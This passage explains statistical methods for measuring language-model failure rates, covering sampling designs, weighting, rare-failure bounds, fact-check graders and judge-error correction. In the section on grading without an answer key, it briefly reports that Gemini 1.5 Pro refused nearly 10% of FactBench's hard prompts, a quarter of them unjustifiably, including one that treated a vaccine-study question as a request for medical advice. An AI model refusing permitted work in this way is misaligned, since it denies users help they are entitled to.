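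Comparing two models takes more queries than measuring one, though giving both models the same queries helps. Let $V$ be the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a query, and $\delta$ the smallest difference in rates worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, Miller gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}.$$

In his example, detecting a difference of three points takes about 1,000 questions. Suppose one model fails on 5% of queries, another fails on 4%, and both fail on the same 2%. Then $V$ is about 0.05, and detecting the one-point difference takes about 3,900 queries. With a separate sample for each model, it would take about 6,700 queries per model.

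### Several queries from the same user

A researcher with a panel of 200 users might collect five queries from each. These 1,000 queries are less informative than 1,000 from different people, because one user's queries tend to be alike. Someone who asks five questions about an obscure video game, for example, may get five wrong answers.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of two queries from the same user, and $m$ the number of queries per user. Leslie Kish's *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, applies to language-model tests, is

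$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Assuming $\rho=0.3$, the design effect is $1+4\times0.3=2.2$. The variance is 2.2 times as large as for independent queries, so the *effective sample size* is $1000/2.2\approx455$. The margin grows from 1.35 to about 2.0 points.

Collecting more queries from the same users soon adds little precision. With 200 users and a within-user correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size cannot exceed $200/0.3\approx667$, even if each user contributes thousands of queries.

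Uneven numbers of queries per user increase the design effect further. The $m$ in the formula then becomes $\sum m_u^2/\sum m_u$, where $m_u$ is the number of queries from user $u$. Suppose 20 of the 200 users contribute 32 queries each and the other 180 contribute two each. The total is still 1,000, but the design effect is 7.1, the effective sample size is about 142 and the margin is 3.6 points.

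Once the answers have grades, the evaluator doesn't have to assume a value for $\rho$. Miller's *clustered standard error* estimates the effect from the scores themselves:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2=\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s).$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score of query $i$ in cluster $c$ (one user's queries), and $\bar s$ is the overall average. The sum runs over all pairs of queries from the same user and is positive if the answers to those queries tend to fail together.

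Near-duplicate queries form clusters too. Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, the ratio was 3.05.

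An evaluator should keep near-duplicates in a sample of real queries, because their number reflects how often people ask those questions. If 40 of 1,000 sampled queries are about last night's election, the evaluator should count all 40 towards the accuracy rate but treat them as a single cluster when calculating the margin of error.

Whether to apply the correction depends on how the evaluator drew the sample, a point that *GYROval* takes from econometrics. A simple random sample of queries from a complete log needs no correction if the evaluator only wants the rate for that log, and if the log is large, few users will appear in the sample twice. The correction is necessary if the evaluator picks users first and then takes several queries from each. It is also necessary if the result is meant to hold for other users or for later months, because the topics people ask about change, for example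 from one election to the next.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how well the design effect predicts real variation. He used GSM-Symbolic, in which each school mathematics problem is a template with changeable names and numbers. The standard deviation of a small model's score from draw to draw was 2.7 points when he drew 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when he drew ten problems from each of ten templates.

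The correlation within a template was 0.74, so Kish's formula predicts a 2.77-fold increase in the standard deviation. On problems that Qiu had held back, the increase was 3.52-fold. The prediction was too low because the 100-template draws each included a large part of a small pool, which made them vary unusually little. After Qiu corrected for this, the prediction was 3.49. This correction is negligible for a log with millions of users, but it would matter for a survey of half the students in a faculty.

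Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50. With Qiu's ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time, and intervals based on resampling whole templates contained it 85% of the time. Ordinary intervals widened using a correlation estimated from other problems contained it 93% of the time. A developer could similarly estimate the correlation within users from last quarter's evaluation and use it to plan the next one. Qiu cautions that the correlation depends on the model as well as the questions, so an earlier estimate is only a guide.

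In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals from Miller's formula were also too narrow when samples were small, and only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster did well. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) relates the formula to mixed-effects models, which estimate one shared correlation for all clusters. If some users' queries are much more alike than others', Miller's formula still targets the correct variance, while the mixed-effects model targets only an approximation of it.

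### Sampling by stratum

Leaving everything to chance can produce too few queries of an important kind. An evaluator who can sort the whole log beforehand can instead divide it into *strata* and draw a random sample from each. Take this invented product:

| Stratum | Share of queries | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts | 70% | 2% | 1.4 points |
| Specialist facts | 25% | 8% | 2.0 points |
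| Recent events | 5% | 30% | 1.5 points |

The overall failure rate is 4.9%. An evaluator who graded equal numbers from each stratum and forgot to weight the results would report 13.3%, the plain average of the three rates.

With shares $p_k$, failure rates $r_k$ and $n_k$ graded queries in stratum $k$, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat R=\sum_k p_k\hat r_k,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat R)=\sum_k\frac{p_k^2\sigma_k^2}{n_k},\qquad \sigma_k=\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}.$$

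Grading one more query in stratum $k$ lowers the variance by about $p_k^2\sigma_k^2/n_k^2$. At the best allocation, this reduction must be the same in every stratum, because otherwise moving a query from one stratum to another would lower the variance further. So $n_k$ must be proportional to $p_k\sigma_k$, which is called Neyman allocation. In the example, $p_k\sigma_k$ is 0.0980, 0.0678 and 0.0229, which divides 1,000 queries into about 519, 359 and 121.

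| Allocation of 1,000 queries | Everyday | Specialist | Recent | Standard error, overall rate | Margin, recent events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 700 | about 250 | about 50 | 0.68 points | ±12.7 points |
| In proportion to shares | 700 | 250 | 50 | 0.65 points | ±12.7 points |
| Neyman | 519 | 359 | 121 | 0.60 points | ±8.2 points |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.66 points | ±4.9 points |

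Neyman allocation is as precise as a simple random sample with about 300 more queries, which is a useful but modest gain. Equal allocation is nearly as precise for the overall rate and much more precise for recent events, so an evaluator who plans to publish separate rates might well prefer it.

Neyman allocation also depends on the failure rates the evaluator is trying to measure. A small pilot or last year's results can supply rough guesses. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the evaluator weights the results by the true shares. Using the wrong shares does bias it. For example, if recent events make up 6% of queries and everyday facts 69%, the overall rate is 5.2%.

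In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a cheaper model to predict where a larger model's results will vary more. The cheaper model answers every question ten times, and they group the questions by how much its answers disagree. They then grade more of the larger model's answers in the groups where they expect more variation. The method matched the precision of simple random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer graded answers, depending on the benchmark, and 22.9% fewer on average.

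In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, allocating the sample in proportion to group size reduced the squared error to 91% of that of simple random sampling. Their method reduced it to 84%, and true Neyman allocation, which requires knowing the answers in advance, reduced it to 83%. In the invented example, the figures are 91% for proportional allocation and 76% for Neyman allocation. Liu and colleagues used benchmarks whose answers a program can check, and they say the method remains difficult to extend to open-ended answers.

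An evaluator who doesn't know what share of users' questions falls into each category can't calculate an overall error rate, but can still show how much the rate could depend on those shares. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* suggests publishing the standard deviation of the categories' error rates divided by their mean. For error rates of 2%, 8% and 30%, this ratio is 0.9, so the unweighted average could be far from the overall rate.

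### Reweighting queries from another source

An outsider may have queries from a public collection but want the failure rate for another product. *Importance weighting* gives each query $x$ the weight $w(x)=P(x)/Q(x)$, where $Q$ is the distribution that supplied the queries and $P$ the one of interest. The estimated rate is a weighted average of the failures $f_i$ (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise):

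$$\hat R_P=\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$ if all the weights are equal and falls as they become more uneven.

In Hicke and Tomlinson's data, factual lookups made up 16.6% of WildChat conversations and 49.2% of Copilot conversations. To make 1,000 random WildChat conversations match Copilot's share of lookups, the 166 lookups each need a weight of $49.2/16.6\approx2.96$ and the other 834 conversations each need a weight of $50.8/83.4\approx0.61$. This weighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 566.

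Weighting makes the estimate less precise when a category is much rarer in the source than among users' queries. If a category makes up 5% of users' queries but only one in 1,000 of the source's, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one query from it, with a weight of 50. The effective sample size falls to about 294, and the estimate shifts by five percentage points depending on whether the model answers that one query correctly.

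The formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ assumes that the weights are unrelated to how variable the scores are. For the Neyman allocation above, it gives 878, although that sample is as precise as a random sample of about 1,300 queries. It is better to base the margin on the standard error, calculated directly as $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2(f_i-\hat R_P)^2}\big/\sum_i w_i$.

If the source contains no queries of some kind, $Q(x)$ is zero for that kind and the weight is undefined. The calculation still produces an estimate, but it covers only the other kinds. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the gap, because it is calculated only from the queries the evaluator has. In the Warsaw study, the missing category (the academic calendar) made up 7.5% of the students' questions. If a model fails on 5% of the other questions, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 4.6% to 12.1%.

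A missing category also hides progress. Sun and colleagues point out that a model can improve substantially on questions of a certain difficulty while its benchmark score barely changes, because the benchmark has few or no questions like them.

The deployment-weighted scores in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) assume that the source covers every kind of query in the target and that the model is as accurate on each kind in the source as in the target. An evaluator can check the first assumption by counting queries of each kind. Checking the second, which failed for the Warsaw chatbot, requires at least some graded queries from the real users.

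### Grading the queries most likely to fail

Most answers from a good model are correct, so grading a random sample mostly confirms what the evaluator expected. Grading mainly the answers that a program flags as doubtful can find more errors, but the error rate among the graded answers will then overstate the model's failure rate. In an invented pool of 10,000 answers, the program flags 1,000, of which 32% are wrong, while 2% of the other 9,000 are wrong. The failure rate for the whole pool is 5%.

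The evaluator grades 500 answers from each group at random and finds 160 and 10 failures. The raw rate is 17%. To correct it, the evaluator weights each graded answer by the number of answers it represents, which is two in the flagged group and 18 in the other:

$$\frac{160\times 2+10\times 18}{10{,}000}=5.0\%.$$

The standard error is about 0.6 points, slightly below the 0.69 of a simple random sample. Grading only the flagged answers would make this correction impossible, because the sample would include none of the 180 errors among the unflagged answers.

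In *active testing*, the evaluator chooses answers one at a time and updates the selection after each grade, so the chance of selection keeps changing. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) handles this with a weighting method called LURE. Suppose the evaluator grades $M$ answers from a pool of $N$ and picks the $m$-th with probability $q_m$. A purely random pick from the answers still ungraded would have had probability $u_m=1/(N-m+1)$. The weight of the $m$-th answer is

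$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\cdot\frac{u_m-q_m}{q_m}.$$

The average of $v_m f_m$ is then an unbiased estimate of the pool's failure rate. If every remaining answer is equally likely to be drawn, $q_m$ equals $u_m$ and the weight is 1. When the pool is much larger than the sample, an answer whose chance of being drawn is ten times $u_m$ gets a weight of about 0.1, and one whose chance is a tenth of $u_m$ gets about 10.

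A failure that the evaluator considered very unlikely can therefore dominate the estimate. Liu and colleagues found that LURE did no better than simple random sampling on any of their four benchmarks, with either of two uncertainty measures guiding the selection. They attribute this to the large weights given to questions that were easy for the smaller model but not for the larger one. Their own method avoids such weights because it sets the chance of selection for whole groups rather than single questions, and no group's chance is more than about five thirds of another's.

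*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) had more success, though with image classification and numerical prediction rather than written answers. Its method mixes a small uniform probability into the selection so that every item has some chance of being chosen, which also limits the weights. It also uses a cheap model's predicted labels for the whole pool to reduce the variance. The simplest version takes the failure rate according to the cheap model and corrects it by the average difference from the human grades. Suppose the cheap model marks 7.0% of the whole pool wrong, and 7.2% of a random sample in which people find 5.1% wrong. The estimate is then $7.0-(7.2-5.1)=4.9\%$. At the best setting, the variance is multiplied by $1-c^2$, where $c$ is the correlation between the human-based estimate and the cheap model's correction term. A correlation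 of 0.7 would roughly halve the variance.

### When failures are rare

If a sample of $n$ random queries contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. At a failure rate $r$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-r)^n$, which is 5% when $r$ is about $-\ln(0.05)/n\approx3/n$. So the true rate could be 0.3% even if 1,000 queries produced no failures. The limit rises to about $4.7/n$ with one failure and $6.3/n$ with two.

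The limit depends on the number of relevant queries. If 2% of queries are about drug doses or legal deadlines, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of them. Even if the model fails on none of those 20, its failure rate on these queries, where errors do the most harm, could still be as high as 14%. An evaluator who wants to show that this rate is below 1% needs about 300 such queries, which is another reason to sample by stratum. Clustering also raises the limit. If 1,000 queries with no failures come from 200 users and the design effect is 2.2, the limit is about 0.7%.

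Showing that a model's failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 queries without a failure. A model with a true rate of 0.05%, half that limit, has only a 22% chance of answering that many queries without failing.

Kaur asks how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. It takes 458 clean queries to multiply the odds of a 0.5% rate against a 1% rate by ten. By the same formula, it takes about 4,600 for 0.05% against 0.1%. Both calculations assume that the queries are roughly independent.

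Some failures are rare for another reason: the model usually answers a query correctly but occasionally doesn't. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, developed a way to estimate such probabilities for harmful responses. They alter a model's internal activity so that it behaves badly more often, sample responses from the altered version, and weight each by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

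$$\hat h(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h_i.$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and altered models assign to response $y_i$, and $h_i$ is 1 if the response is harmful. This is importance weighting again, applied to responses instead of queries. If the altered model fails 1,000 times as often, each failure gets a weight of about 1/1,000.

On five open models, the method's estimates roughly matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 responses were enough to estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary responses would have a 5% chance of containing at least one failure. The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per query and left out queries in which none of these failed, so it can't confirm the method's smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a million.

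Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. The estimated probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, it rose from about one in ten million for the original to 28% for the worst rewording. Direct sampling broadly confirmed the high estimates.

They also used the results to forecast behaviour on unseen queries. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries whose failure probability is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries has a failure probability above $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. They estimated $F$ from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and the forecasts for the other 70% were accurate. But with 25 rewordings per request, nearly every request must have had some in both parts, so the forecasts were tested mostly on new wordings of requests already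 used to estimate $F$. Qiu found the same flaw in his own first analysis, where problems derived from the same original question appeared on both sides of the split, and he recommends splitting by original question.

The method should also work for rare factual errors if a grader can recognise them. For example, a developer could estimate how often a model gives the wrong dose on a question it nearly always answers correctly. Angell and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with 20 leading questions, including one about the mating habits of a fictitious octopus. Their method was at least as accurate as direct sampling at estimating how often two models made things up, but its advantage was smaller than for rarer kinds of failure.

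Two requirements would be harder to meet for ordinary mistakes. The evaluator needs access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial products. The altered model must also make the same mistakes as the original, only more often. A model altered to invent facts more often may never misread a table the way the original occasionally does. Most estimates would then be too low, for the same reason that reweighting fails when the source lacks a kind of query.

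The result is also a probability for one query, so estimating an overall rate still requires a random sample of users' queries. Angell and colleagues leave estimating rates on realistic everyday queries to future work. The size of the random sample limits the forecast, even if the evaluator measures each query precisely. If none of 1,000 random queries has a failure probability above 10%, up to 0.3% of all queries could still have one.

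## Grading answers without an answer key

All these methods assume that the evaluator can tell whether an answer failed. This is easy on SimpleQA, because each question comes with an answer key and the grader only has to compare the model's answer with it. A user's question has no key and may not have one definitive right answer.

Someone who asks how old Washington is could mean the city or the state. The right answer to "what is the base rate?" depends on the day, so a grader who checks a September answer in December has to find September's rate among newer web pages. Reputable sources give different lengths for the Amazon and different death tolls for most wars. Many answers are long, and a grader may have to find one false statement among twenty true ones.

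An evaluator can settle some of this beforehand by instructing graders, for example, to accept any reading of the question that fits the earlier turns, to judge each answer by the facts on the day of the query, and to accept any figure that a reputable source supports. The graders still have to find out what the facts are.

### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Graders usually split the answer into claims, look for evidence on each, and combine the verdicts. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built a grader of this kind, VERIFY, to choose the prompts for FactBench.

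VERIFY first uses the language model Llama 3 70B to divide the answer into small units and label each as a fact, a claim, an instruction, a disclaimer, a question or something else. The model then rewrites only the facts and claims so that each makes sense alone, because nobody can check "She won the best actress award" without knowing who she is and which award she won.

Next, the model writes a Google query for the claim, reads the snippets that come back and improves the query, for five rounds in all. It then summarises the evidence and judges the claim supported, unsupported or undecidable. An answer's "factual precision" is the share of its claims judged supported, and a model's score is the average over its answers.

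OpenAI graded GPT-5's answers to open-ended public prompts in a similar way. Its o3 model listed the relevant claims, checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool, and marked each claim true, false or unsure.

Checking an answer's claims misses some failures. If the first step misses a claim, it isn't checked, and if an answer leaves out the fact the user needed, there is no claim to check. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure such omissions. Factual precision also doesn't account for refusals. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused nearly 10% of FactBench's hard prompts, and a quarter of its refusals were unjustified. In one case it treated a question about studies of COVID vaccine intervals as a request for medical advice.

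The score also depends heavily on the grading method. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues ran VERIFY and three earlier methods on the same models:

| Grading method | GPT-4o, hard prompts | GPT-4o, easy prompts | Llama 3.1 405B, easy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 57.1% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| SAFE | 67.4% | 79.3% | 78.9% |
| VERIFY | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.6% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 87.4% | 94.6% | 93.7% |

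GPT-4o's precision on the hard prompts ranges from 57% to 87%, depending on the grading method. Rankings also vary by method. Of the four models that all the methods graded, Llama 3.1 405B ranked first on the easy prompts under FactScore and last under VERIFY. The methods divide answers differently. FactScore, designed for biographies, splits them into pieces so small that some lose the context needed to check them. When a search finds nothing, FactCheck-GPT relies on GPT-3.5's internal knowledge, while VERIFY marks the claim undecidable.

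### Claims that the evidence doesn't settle

Suppose a grader checks 1,000 claims and finds 800 supported, 60 unsupported and 140 undecidable (invented numbers). The error rate depends mostly on what the evaluator does with the 140:

| Treatment of undecidable claims | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Count them all as wrong | 20.0% |
| Count 43% of them as wrong | 12.0% |
| Leave them out | 7.0% |
| Count them all as right | 6.0% |

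Factual precision uses the first rule, since any unsupported claim lowers the score. The 43% comes from a check of 570 claims that VERIFY had labeled undecidable. Two people investigated them and judged 57% factual and 43% not.

On the strength of this, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues gave undecidable claims half the weight of unsupported ones in the "hallucination score" that they used to select prompts:

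$$H=\frac{\text{unsupported}+0.5\times\text{undecidable}}{\sqrt{\text{all checkable claims}}}.$$

The square root keeps the score sensitive to errors in long answers. An answer with one wrong claim out of four and an answer with five out of a hundred both score 0.5, so $H$ is not an error rate, though it may be useful for finding bad answers.

A single weight for all models can also distort comparisons. Of GPT-4o's undecidable claims, 31.6% were not factual, compared with 49.0% of Llama 3.1 405B's. Two models with the invented verdicts above would have different error rates, 10.4% with GPT-4o's share and 12.9% with Llama's.

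A model's wording also affects its score. Llama 3.1 405B made fewer unsupported claims than the smaller 70B version but the most undecidable claims of the four models, mainly because it often used adjectives such as "solid" and "well-known". Its precision on the hard prompts was 1.5 points below the smaller model's. A user may not care whether a hotel is "well-known", so an evaluator could reasonably tell the grader to ignore such words. For the remaining undecidable claims, the safest course is to have people check a random sample from each model, and to publish the rate both with all of them counted as right and with all of them counted as wrong.

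### VERIFY's agreement with people

To test VERIFY, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used it to split four models' answers to 40 FactBench prompts into 4,467 units. Two people independently judged each unit and agreed 85.9% of the time on whether it was factual. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, which is high because most claims are factual.

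VERIFY's results per response had a correlation of 0.97 with people's for factual claims and 0.73 for the rest. These are probably correlations between counts of claims. Correlations between shares would be equal, because every claim falls into one group or the other. Any grader will count more factual claims in a longer response, which raises the correlation for those claims. FactScore reached 0.90 on them but only 0.29 on the rest. The correlation for the rest is therefore more informative, and VERIFY's 0.73 was the highest of the four methods.

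Plain accuracy was misleading in the same way. FactCheck-GPT agreed with people most often, largely because it tended to accept claims and most claims were true. VERIFY did best on balanced accuracy, which averages a grader's accuracy on factual claims and its accuracy on all other claims.

### OpenAI's check of its GPT-5 grader

OpenAI used a different grader, also a model with web access, to measure GPT-5's error rates on ChatGPT-like prompts. It validated the grader by having people independently assess claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which gave the company confidence in the grader.

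This argument is plausible. Checking claims is tedious, and a person who is short of time may pass a wrong date that a model would look up. But the 75% by itself says very little, because so few claims are wrong. Take 1,000 invented claims, of which 50 are wrong:

| Invented grader | Wrong claims flagged (of 50) | Correct claims flagged (of 950) | Agreement with the truth | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
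| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0% |
| Misses half the errors | 25 | 25 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Catches most errors | 40 | 48 | 94.2% | 8.8% |

The grader that never flags an answer as wrong grades more answers correctly than the one that catches most errors. The error rate measured by the second grader is exactly right, but only because the number of correct answers it flags happens to equal the number of errors it misses.

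In OpenAI's chart, the production grader marked 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.9% of GPT-4o's as incorrect, with the other two models in between. The grader and people disagreed on 25% of the validation claims. If those claims were an ordinary sample of this traffic, people must have rejected at least 12% of them that the grader had accepted. For gpt-5-thinking alone, the figure would be at least 20%. That is hard to reconcile with the grader finding more errors than people do, unless most of the people's objections were mistaken. Perhaps OpenAI chose a sample with many flagged claims, or let people answer "can't tell" and counted that as disagreement.

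The system card doesn't report how many claims people checked, how OpenAI chose the claims, who the people were, how often they agreed with one another, or whether they knew which verdict was the grader's. It gives no separate figures for missed errors and false alarms, or for each model. People assessed only claims that the grader had extracted, so the check couldn't reveal errors in claims the grader had missed. Agreement on whether a claim is factual also doesn't show that the grader separates major errors from minor ones, and the figure of 4.8% of responses with a major error depends on that distinction.

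### Correcting the flagged rate

The two missing figures, for missed errors and false alarms, are the ones an evaluator needs to correct the result. Let $f$ be the share of answers that the grader flags as failures and $r$ the true failure rate. The grader's *sensitivity*, Se, is the chance that it flags a failed answer. Its *specificity*, Sp, is the chance that it passes an acceptable one. Every flag is either a failure the grader caught or a false alarm, so

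$$f=\mathrm{Se}\cdot r+(1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-r),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r=\frac{f+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. (They estimate the share of correct answers, so what they call sensitivity is specificity here.)

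Suppose the grader flags 10% of answers and its sensitivity is 0.80. Per 1,000 answers, the result depends on specificity as follows:

| Specificity | Failures flagged | False alarms | Failures missed | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 53 | 47 | 13 | 6.7% |
| 0.92 | 22 | 78 | 6 | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Lowering specificity from 0.95 to 0.92 cuts the estimate by more than half. The same three-point drop in sensitivity, from 0.80 to 0.77, would only raise it from 6.7% to 6.9%. Specificity has the larger effect because nearly all the answers are acceptable. At a failure rate of 5%, a one-point drop in specificity raises the flagged rate by 0.95 points, while a one-point drop in sensitivity lowers it by 0.05 points.

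If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, its missed failures and false alarms balance when 20% of answers fail. The raw flagged rate is too high when fewer answers fail than that, and too low when more do. Good models will usually fail on less than 20% of ordinary queries, so their raw rate will usually be too high.

As models improve, graders have to improve too. If a grader wrongly rejects one correct claim in 125, a model that makes no errors will have a measured error rate of 0.8%.

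Small false-alarm rates on claims also add up over a long response. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of correct claims, independently of one another, it will flag at least one claim in about a third of fully correct 20-claim responses ($1-0.98^{20}\approx0.33$). An evaluator who wants a failure rate per response should therefore measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity on whole responses.

When a behaviour is rare, most of a grader's flags can be false even if the grader is excellent. Suppose a model fabricates facts in 0.1% of its responses, and a grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.998. The grader will flag 0.28% of responses, and its *precision*, the share of those flags that are right, will be only 29%.

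The GPT-5.6 system card includes OpenAI's forecasts of how often the model would misbehave in several ways, some of which were higher than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI considers these increases low-risk, partly because fabricated facts are very rare and partly because the judge for that category "is known to have lower precision". The system card doesn't give a figure for the judge's precision.

A judge's low precision is a good reason to distrust the flagged rate itself, but a weaker reason to dismiss an increase in that rate. If the judge has the same sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) on both models' responses, the flagged rates differ by $(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)$ times the true difference, so false alarms shrink a real increase slightly but don't create one. Apart from chance, the judge produces a spurious increase only if it makes false alarms more often, or catches a larger share of the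 real cases, on the new model's responses.

### The margin of error after correction

In practice the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity, by having people grade some of the same answers. If people find $m_1$ failures and $m_0$ acceptable answers, and the model grades $n$ answers in all, the variance that Lee and colleagues give becomes, in terms of failures,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\approx\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n}+r^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}+(1-r)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0}}{(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2}.$$

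Suppose the model grades 10,000 answers and flags 10%, and people grade 500 other answers drawn at random from the same log. At a failure rate of 6.7%, the 500 will contain about 33 failures and 467 acceptable answers. If the model's sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95, the estimated failure rate is 6.7%, plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. An evaluator who treated sensitivity and specificity as known would report a margin of plus or minus 0.8 points.

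Three quarters of the variance comes from the uncertainty about specificity, so grading another million answers by machine would barely help. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with 1,000 machine grades and 200 human ones, intervals that accounted for both kinds of uncertainty contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few values where the two kinds of error canceled.

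The 500 human grades would have done better alone. They estimate the failure rate directly, with a margin of 2.2 points, so the evaluator has graded 10,000 answers by machine and ended up less certain. Lee and colleagues worked out when this happens. If sensitivity and specificity are both $q$ and the supply of machine grades is unlimited, the corrected estimate beats the human grades only if

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}<r(1-r).$$

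At a failure rate of 5%, $q$ has to be at least 0.96. Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to beat human grading, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### Combining machine grades with a human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same data. It starts from the human grades and uses the machine grades to find out whether the human sample happened to contain unusually many or few doubtful answers. Let $h_i$ be a person's grade for answer $i$ (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and $g_i$ the machine's. With $n$ answers graded by both and $N$ others graded only by machine, the estimate is

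$$\hat r=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}g_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i-\lambda g_i\right).$$

With $\lambda=1$, this is the same correction as in the earlier example with a cheap model's grades. Now suppose people find failures in 6.8% of the 500 answers, and the machine flags 10.4% of the same 500 and 10.0% of the other 10,000. With $\lambda=0.5$, the estimate is $0.5\times10.0+6.8-0.5\times10.4=6.6\%$. This is slightly below 6.8% because the human sample contained slightly more doubtful answers than the full log.

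*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, however bad the grader. The machine's average flag rate is the same in both groups apart from chance, so its bias cancels. A bad choice of $\lambda$ only makes the estimate less precise. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the best $\lambda$ as roughly $r(1-r)J/[f(1-f)]$, where $J=\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1$. This value approaches zero as the grader gets worse, and at zero the estimate uses only the human grades.

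With the same 500 human grades and 10,000 machine grades, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±2.9 points |
| Human grades only | ±2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda=1$ | ±2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda=0.5$ (about the best value) | ±1.7 points |

The estimate in the last row is as precise as one from about 790 human grades. This equivalent number of grades is called the effective sample size, and *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, uses it to measure success. The paper also cautions that the usual intervals become less reliable when people grade only a few answers, and suggests resampling methods instead. If failures are rare, even 500 human grades may include too few failures for the usual intervals to be reliable.

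### An example from Amazon

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) applied the method to real search queries from an Amazon shopping service in India. Many of its customers type Hindi words in Latin script, and Amazon wanted to know whether rewriting their queries with a language model would improve the results. One version translated queries and fixed typing errors. Another did the same but kept Indian words, such as "kurti", that appear in product listings.

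Engineers graded the results for 100 queries in about two hours, and Claude 3 Sonnet graded the results for another 8,400. The grades were used to estimate the share of top results that were relevant, with $\lambda$ set at 0.95. Divekar and Majumder shifted the published levels to keep them confidential, so only the differences between them are meaningful. Both versions scored higher than the unmodified search on the combined estimate. In a live experiment, the first version raised daily sales by 4.07% and the second by 1.74%, and Amazon adopted the first.

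Divekar and Majumder say that their method correctly predicted which version would win. Their detailed results are less convincing. They estimated relevance for the top one, two and four results, with partly relevant products counted first as irrelevant and then as relevant:

| Source of the estimate | Comparisons in which the first version led |
|---|---|
| 100 human-graded queries alone | 6 of 6 |
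| Claude 3 Sonnet alone | 0 of 6 |
| Combined estimate | 3 of 6 |

The combined estimates for the two versions were never more than 0.9 points apart. With $\lambda$ close to 1, Sonnet's higher grades for the second version seem to have cancelled much of the difference the human grades showed. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that adding machine grades improved the choice between versions. It also doesn't prove that the human grades were right, because 100 queries is a small sample and sales aren't the same as relevance.

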